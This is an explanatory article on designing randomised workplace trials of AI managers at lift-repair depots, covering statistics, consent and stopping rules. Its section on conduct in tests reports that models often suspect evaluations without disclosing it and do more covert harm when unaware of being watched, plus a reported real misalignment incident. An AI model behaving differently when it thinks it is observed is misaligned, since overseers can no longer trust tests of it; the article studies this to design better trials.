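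Old results can also be used to check the early measures. If three-month skill tests correctly predicted the one-year results of the last four versions, a firm can place some trust in them for the fifth, provided that version gets its early results in the same way. A firm that wants to still be able to use a manager when its long-run results arrive can choose a model whose weights it can keep on its own computers. It may then have to choose between a manager with a year of proven results and a newer one that looks better after three months.

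## How would one test an AI manager in a working organisation?

A company could test an AI manager by drawing lots to decide which depots get one. This would be as fair as the Essex experiment, but with real customers and enough time for bad decisions to cause trouble. As of December 2026, no company seems to have published such a trial. Existing comparisons are small, are not clearly random, or gave the manager very little to do.

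### The comparisons so far

A company that employs university students to do marketing for small businesses used an AI manager to help the students plan their hours, remind them of deadlines and check their timekeeping. Inspira, an American software firm, built the system. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* reports that the AI got workers to plan their day in advance 44% of the time, compared with 45% for a human manager and 72% for the two together. The figures for logging in on time were 42%, 44% and 46%, respectively.

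The study covered 26 of the firm's 83 employees in three groups of about nine people each. If planning habits vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between two groups of nine has a standard error of about 12 points. The near tie between the AI and the human manager is then compatible with either being 20 points better. The 72% is less likely to be due to chance, but punctuality hardly changed in the same group.

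*Is There Management Potential for AI?*, by Grensing-Pophal, describes what appears to be the same study but gives quite different figures, 74.32% for the AI and 60.41% for the human manager. The 74% may belong to the group that had both an AI and a human manager. Neither Grensing-Pophal nor the BBC explains how the groups were formed, and Inspira, which sells the software, helped to run the study. The study is poor evidence that AI and human managers are equally good, and the software is now at least two years old.

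Li and Bitterly, in *AI Managers May Be Efficient*, surveyed 400 food delivery riders in two Chinese cities. For half of them, an algorithm alone assigned orders, penalised delays and decided whom to dismiss. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who checked in daily, changed unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. Li and Bitterly conclude that workers trust AI managers less than human ones. Unlike in most experiments, the participants' pay really did depend on an algorithm. But a platform may keep human managers where riders are hard to replace, and may treat those riders better in other ways too. In a separate study, 400 American employees imagined doing this job under an AI system or a human manager. This removes the differences between the two groups of riders, but the manager's decisions had no real consequences for the participants.

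People may be poor at predicting how they would feel about an AI manager. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with online workers in which AI and human management did not differ significantly in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. But in a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

### Assigning whole depots

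The lift company should assign managers to whole depots. Northgate's eight technicians share vans, shifts and customers, so if four of them had an AI manager, the other four would have to work around its decisions. Statisticians call the random assignment of whole groups cluster randomisation.

It requires more people, because technicians at one depot have the same manager, roads and weather, and so tend to have similar results. If each depot has m technicians, and the results of two technicians at the same depot have a correlation of r, then

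design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

A trial that assigns whole depots needs more people than one that assigns individuals, by a factor called the design effect. With eight technicians per depot and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. A survey of 320 technicians in 40 depots then provides about as much information as a survey of 133 unrelated people. Having ten times as many technicians in each depot would raise that equivalent to only about 190, so a company that wants a more precise answer needs more depots rather than larger ones.

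The trial also needs several human managers. If one person runs all the human-managed depots, the trial compares the software with that person and shows little about human managers in general.

### Four arms

The groups that a trial compares are called arms. Four of them cover most of what a buyer wants to know:

| | No human manager | Human manager |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI manager** | A simple rule | Human alone |
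| **AI manager** | AI alone | Both |

The rule might send each job to the nearest free technician, with somebody on call for emergencies. Few companies would want to run depots that way, but without this arm a trial can't show how much either manager adds. The Inspira study left it out, so nobody knows how often the students would have planned their day without any manager. If the figure is 17%, the AI added 27 points, the human manager 28 and the two together 55, which is the sum of their separate effects. If it is 40%, the AI added 4 points and the human 5, but together they added 32, which would be remarkable because it is far more than the sum.

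The arm with the AI alone still has an overseer, who should cover as many depots as they would after the trial.

### Freezing the configuration

The AI manager has to stay the same throughout the trial. Agachan and colleagues, in their experiment on laptop reports, pinned the versions of their models, set randomness to zero and recorded the model name each supplier's service returned. A company also needs to fix the rest of the configuration, including the rules for updating the AI's memory. The human arm needs some stability too, because the comparison would change halfway through if head office sent all its human managers on a training course in month four.

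A supplier may withdraw the model before the year-long trial ends, and a dangerous fault must be fixed at once. The plan should therefore specify who may change the configuration and for what reasons. After a change, the company should report results for each version separately and for both combined. Alternatively, it could test the supplier's service as a whole, including any upgrades.

### Outcomes, including harm to workers

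The company should choose one main outcome before the trial starts and publish the choice. If it measures twenty unrelated outcomes and the managers are equally good, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will pass the usual 5% significance threshold.

The test also needs to measure harm to workers directly, because workers may not complain about it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 382 people to managers in the video game Minecraft. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. One AI manager followed rules about how quickly the worker progressed, and another had learned from people's ratings of gameplay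 videos.

| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Fairness and motivation compared with the human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers did not find their treatment clearly less fair. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the lower pay.

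The evidence that workers stayed motivated is weaker than the title suggests. The 95% interval for the change in motivation under the rule-based AI runs from −0.20 to 0.05, which includes the drop of 0.14 that Dong and colleagues found under the harsher AI. The human managers were also generous, rating 46% of attempts as advanced although only 31% of workers had described themselves that way. A stricter human manager would have narrowed the gap in pay. People may also accept losing 30 cents in a game but resist a similar cut to their wages.

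A lift company should use its records to measure pay, hours, late rota changes, injuries and dismissals, and surveys to measure what the records don't cover. It should also track how often technicians ask for an exception to an assignment, how often they get one and how long they wait for an answer. A worker interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* said that after an AI recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Few requests for exceptions could therefore mean either that the assignments are good or that technicians have stopped objecting.

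The figures have to include technicians who leave. Suppose a quarter of an AI manager's technicians rate their job at 3 out of 10 and quit, while the rest rate it at 7. A year-end survey of those who remain gives an average of 7, but the average for everyone who had that manager is 6.

### One design with numbers

Suppose a larger lift company has 84 depots and assigns 21 to each of the trial's four arms. It has records for the twelve months before the trial, which also lasts twelve months. Each depot's result is the change in its average monthly repairs from the first year to the second.

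As at Northgate, a depot's monthly repairs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20, so the change in its monthly average from one year to the next has a standard deviation of 20 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or 8.2. Depots also change for local reasons, such as a new hospital nearby. If this adds a standard deviation of 8, the total is √(8.2² + 8²), or 11.4. With 21 depots per arm, the power formula used for the Essex task then gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 repairs a month between two arms, which is 5% of a depot's output.

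| Months before and during the trial | Depots per arm needed to detect 10 repairs a month |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 31 |
| 12 and 12 | 21 |
| 24 and 24 | 16 |

Extra months help less and less, because they average out monthly noise but not the depots' own changes. Even an endless trial would need about ten depots per arm. To detect a difference of five repairs, about what a good manager might add at Northgate, the company would need 82 depots per arm, or 328 in all.

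The company learns more from its 84 depots if it compares the 42 that have an AI manager with the 42 that don't. It can then detect an average difference as small as 7 repairs. It is harder to establish whether the AI and a human manager together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, because that extra gain would have to be about 14 repairs to be detected.

This trial is too small to detect rare harm. Each arm has 168 technicians. If 2% of them are injured in a normal year, each arm would have about three injuries, and a manager who doubled the risk would add only three or four more. Overtime and near misses are more common, so they may give an earlier warning.

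### When the overseer takes over

During a year, some overseers will lose patience with the AI and put a person in charge. The company should still analyse those depots as AI depots. Suppose there are twenty AI depots and twenty human ones, and repairs at the human depots stay the same. Fifteen of the AI depots gain 10 repairs a month. At the other five, the AI causes so much confusion that a person takes over, and they finish the year doing 10 fewer repairs a month. The average gain across all twenty AI depots is 5 repairs a month, but it would be 10 if the company left out the five where a person took over.

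| How the analyst counts the five depots | AI depots | Human depots | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As AI depots, as assigned | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Leaves them out | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| As human depots | +10 | −2 | +12 |

Leaving out the five depots doubles the apparent benefit because it removes the AI's failures. Counting them as human depots is worse, because it also attributes those failures to the human managers. The correct figure, +5, is what the company would gain by adopting the AI with overseers like these. It doesn't show how the AI would perform without overseers, so the company should report the number of takeovers alongside it.

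### Introducing the AI in steps

A company that has already decided to give every depot an AI manager can still learn about its effects by choosing the order by lottery. In a stepped rollout, 42 depots might form six groups of seven. The first group gets the AI manager in month 3, and another group follows every two months until the last one switches in month 13. Until then, the company can compare depots that have the AI manager with those still waiting for it.

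By the end of month 12, the first group has had the AI for ten months and only the last group still does not have it. The company therefore has no comparison for anything that happens after ten months of use, and its evidence on the tenth month comes from seven depots with the AI and seven without.

Effects that grow over time can also mislead the analyst. Suppose the AI adds 4 repairs a month at first and 10 later, as it learns about a depot. When the second group gets the AI, its repairs rise by 4 a month. Over the same period, the AI's effect in the first group grows from 4 to 10, so that group's repairs rise by 6. An analyst who uses the first group as a comparison will conclude that the AI reduced repairs by 2. The standard two-way model makes some of these comparisons, so the analyst should compare each group only with depots that are still waiting for the AI.

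### Alternating managers

Delivery companies often test dispatch rules by switching between them at the same location, which is called a switchback design. The lift company could have an AI manager run a depot in some weeks and a person run it in others, choosing the weeks at random.

Each depot then serves as its own comparison, so the trial needs fewer depots to detect a given difference. Suppose twenty depots each spend half of a twelve-month trial under an AI manager and half under a human one. The estimated difference has a standard error of 11.5/√20, or 2.6 repairs a month, so the company can detect a difference of about 7. If it instead gave ten of those depots an AI manager and ten a human one for the whole year, it could detect only a difference of about 14. With that design, it would need about 80 depots to detect a difference of 7.

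That calculation assumes that a manager's influence ends with the week. Suppose the AI's scheduling adds repairs at a rate of 10 a month in the weeks it manages, and half of that gain carries over into the following week because the human manager inherits a tidy job list. If the two managers alternate weeks, the measured difference is only 5 a month. The analyst can leave out the first day or two after each switch, which reduces the effect of leftover jobs but doesn't remove effects that last longer.

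Carryover rules out switching when the manager's work involves trust, hiring or training. A technician hired by the AI is still there in the human manager's weeks. If the AI cancels training, repairs suffer equally under both managers, so the comparison doesn't show the damage. Lazear and colleagues found that a boss's influence can last for months, so even monthly turns would be far too short. Workers can also exploit the timetable. If a manager as lenient about leave as Luna were in charge every other week, technicians would soon learn to save their requests for those weeks.

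Switching is therefore a good way to test how an AI assigns the next repair or plans a route, but testing everything a manager does requires depots that keep the same manager throughout the trial.

### Neighbouring depots

Suppose two depots in the same city each do 200 repairs a month. One gets an AI manager that answers customers within seconds and wins ten jobs that would have gone to the other depot. The trial compares 210 repairs with 190 and finds an effect of 20 repairs a month, although the company does as many repairs as before.

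Shared customers are one source of this interference. Depots may also share suppliers, and an AI that orders every door motor in the warehouse will improve its own figures while depots run by humans wait for parts. Staff can also move between depots. If technicians who dislike the AI transfer to a nearby depot run by a human, that manager may gain experienced staff or discontented ones.

The usual remedy is to assign whole cities, so that depots that share customers are in the same arm. This reduces precision. If each city has three depots and the changes in their output have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6. Each arm then needs 34 depots instead of 21, which means twelve cities per arm. If the company suspects that AI depots gain output by taking it from their neighbours, it can also vary the share of AI depots between cities and check whether a city's total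 output rises with that share.

### The label and the conduct

Workers may react to the label "AI manager" regardless of what the manager does. Participants in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* believed that a human or an AI manager would choose the best of three players in a puzzle, but there was no manager and the winner was random. Differences in how they rated the managers could therefore come only from the label, winning or losing, or chance.

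Before the game, the 556 participants rated human managers somewhat above AI ones. Afterwards, winners raised their ratings and losers lowered them, most steeply for AI managers presented as female. This last finding is shaky because there were six kinds of manager and the researchers analysed men and women separately, which leaves about 31 losers for each combination.

In the larger follow-up, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, the penalty for female AI managers did not reappear. With written descriptions, the AI's gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings. With computer-generated faces, people rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, mainly after winning. In the written version, winning or losing accounted for roughly 5% to 8% of the variation in each rating, while describing the manager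 as highly competent accounted for at most about 1%.

This means that the AI's name, face and description belong in a company trial's frozen configuration, and that a manager who makes favourable decisions will get better ratings whether or not the decisions are sound. Neither experiment shows how long a reaction to the label lasts; the whole session in the first took about twelve minutes. The effect may also extend to how workers see themselves. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* covers five pre-registered studies, some with a live manager built on the early language model GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions.

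Laboratory researchers can separate the effect of believing a manager is an AI from the effect of how it manages by keeping participants unsure which kind of manager they have. In a workplace, employees would probably work it out within a week. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found that people in human–AI teams correctly identified whether their teammate was a human or an AI 94.5% of the time.

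A company can instead separate who makes the decisions from who delivers them, and tell everyone the truth about both. At some depots, a person announces assignments that the AI has chosen. At others, the AI sends out assignments that a person has chosen. Suppose monthly repairs turn out like this:

| | A person delivers | The AI delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | 200 | 194 |
| **The AI decides** | 208 | 202 |

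The full table shows that the AI's decisions add 8 repairs and its delivery loses 6, so the company should let the AI decide and a person deliver. In a trial with only the usual two arms, the comparison would be 202 with 200, and the AI would appear to make little difference. Even the full trial doesn't completely separate deciding from delivering, because a person may soften an order or quietly change it, and technicians who know that the AI decided may still resent the order.

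### Conduct in tests and conduct in use

The AI manager may also notice that it is in a trial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Models don't always reveal such suspicions. In the same institute's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. An AI manager's overseer may therefore see no sign in its messages that it suspects a test.

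Awareness of being tested seems to affect how models behave. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they increased it. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as Claude Mythos 5 later showed in a real incident.

The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected a test, not how often it behaved differently, and in an alignment evaluation its suspicion was correct. A trial depends on the difference between how often the model suspects a test during testing and during ordinary use. A model that suspects a test in 96% of tests and 95% of its real work will probably behave much the same in both. If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, good conduct in tests is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in that work.

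An AI manager is less likely to recognise a field trial as a test, because the customers, technicians and broken lifts are real. The company can still reveal the trial by naming the memory file "pilot" or mentioning the trial in the instructions. It should give the AI the same inputs, tools and monitoring that it would have after the trial. To check whether the AI behaves differently when it knows about the trial, the company can add an accurate notice about it to the instructions at a random half of the AI depots. If overtime is lower at the depots with the notice, the AI probably treats technicians better when it thinks somebody is checking. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, since the AI may have worked out that it was in a trial at the other depots as well.

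Human managers may also work unusually hard for a year if they know that head office is comparing them with software. A check some months after the trial ends would help to show whether the performance of either kind of manager has declined.

### Consent, the employer and stopping early

Technicians can't consent as freely as laboratory volunteers, because the request comes from their employer and one technician can't opt out when the whole depot has the same manager. The company can offer a transfer to a depot with a human manager, without loss of pay or seniority. Anyone who accepts should still be counted under their original depot in the results. The company can also seek agreement from a union or elected representatives, ask an independent ethics committee to review the plan, and guarantee that nobody earns less because of the lottery. Workers need this guarantee because they might not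 object to lower pay from an AI, as in the Minecraft experiment.

The company remains the legal employer in every arm, as Andon Labs was for the people Luna hired. It must pay wages and is responsible for safety, discrimination and wrongful dismissal, whichever software made the recommendation. In the European Union, data protection law also restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes alone. The plan should therefore name the people who can approve a dismissal or formal warning, and let every technician appeal to one of them. The trial then tests the AI's recommendations together with the approvers' judgement, so it can't show how well an AI manager dismisses people on its own. The company should log how often approvers reject a recommendation.

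The rules for stopping need to be set before anyone sees a result. Some should apply to single depots. For example, if an AI manager sends a technician to work on a lift without the required safety check, a person should take over that depot the same day, but the analysis should still count it as an AI depot.

Stopping the whole trial is a statistical decision, and repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a committee looks at the results every three months for a year and stops the trial as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold. If the managers are equally good, it will still stop the trial about 13% of the time. Requiring a difference of 2.36 standard errors at each check, instead of 1.96, reduces this to 5%.

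The committee could keep the strict threshold for declaring the AI a success but stop the trial for harm on weaker evidence, since returning to human managers unnecessarily would do much less damage than a year of avoidable injuries. Its members should be independent of the supplier and of the managers who chose the software, because both have reasons to want the trial to continue.
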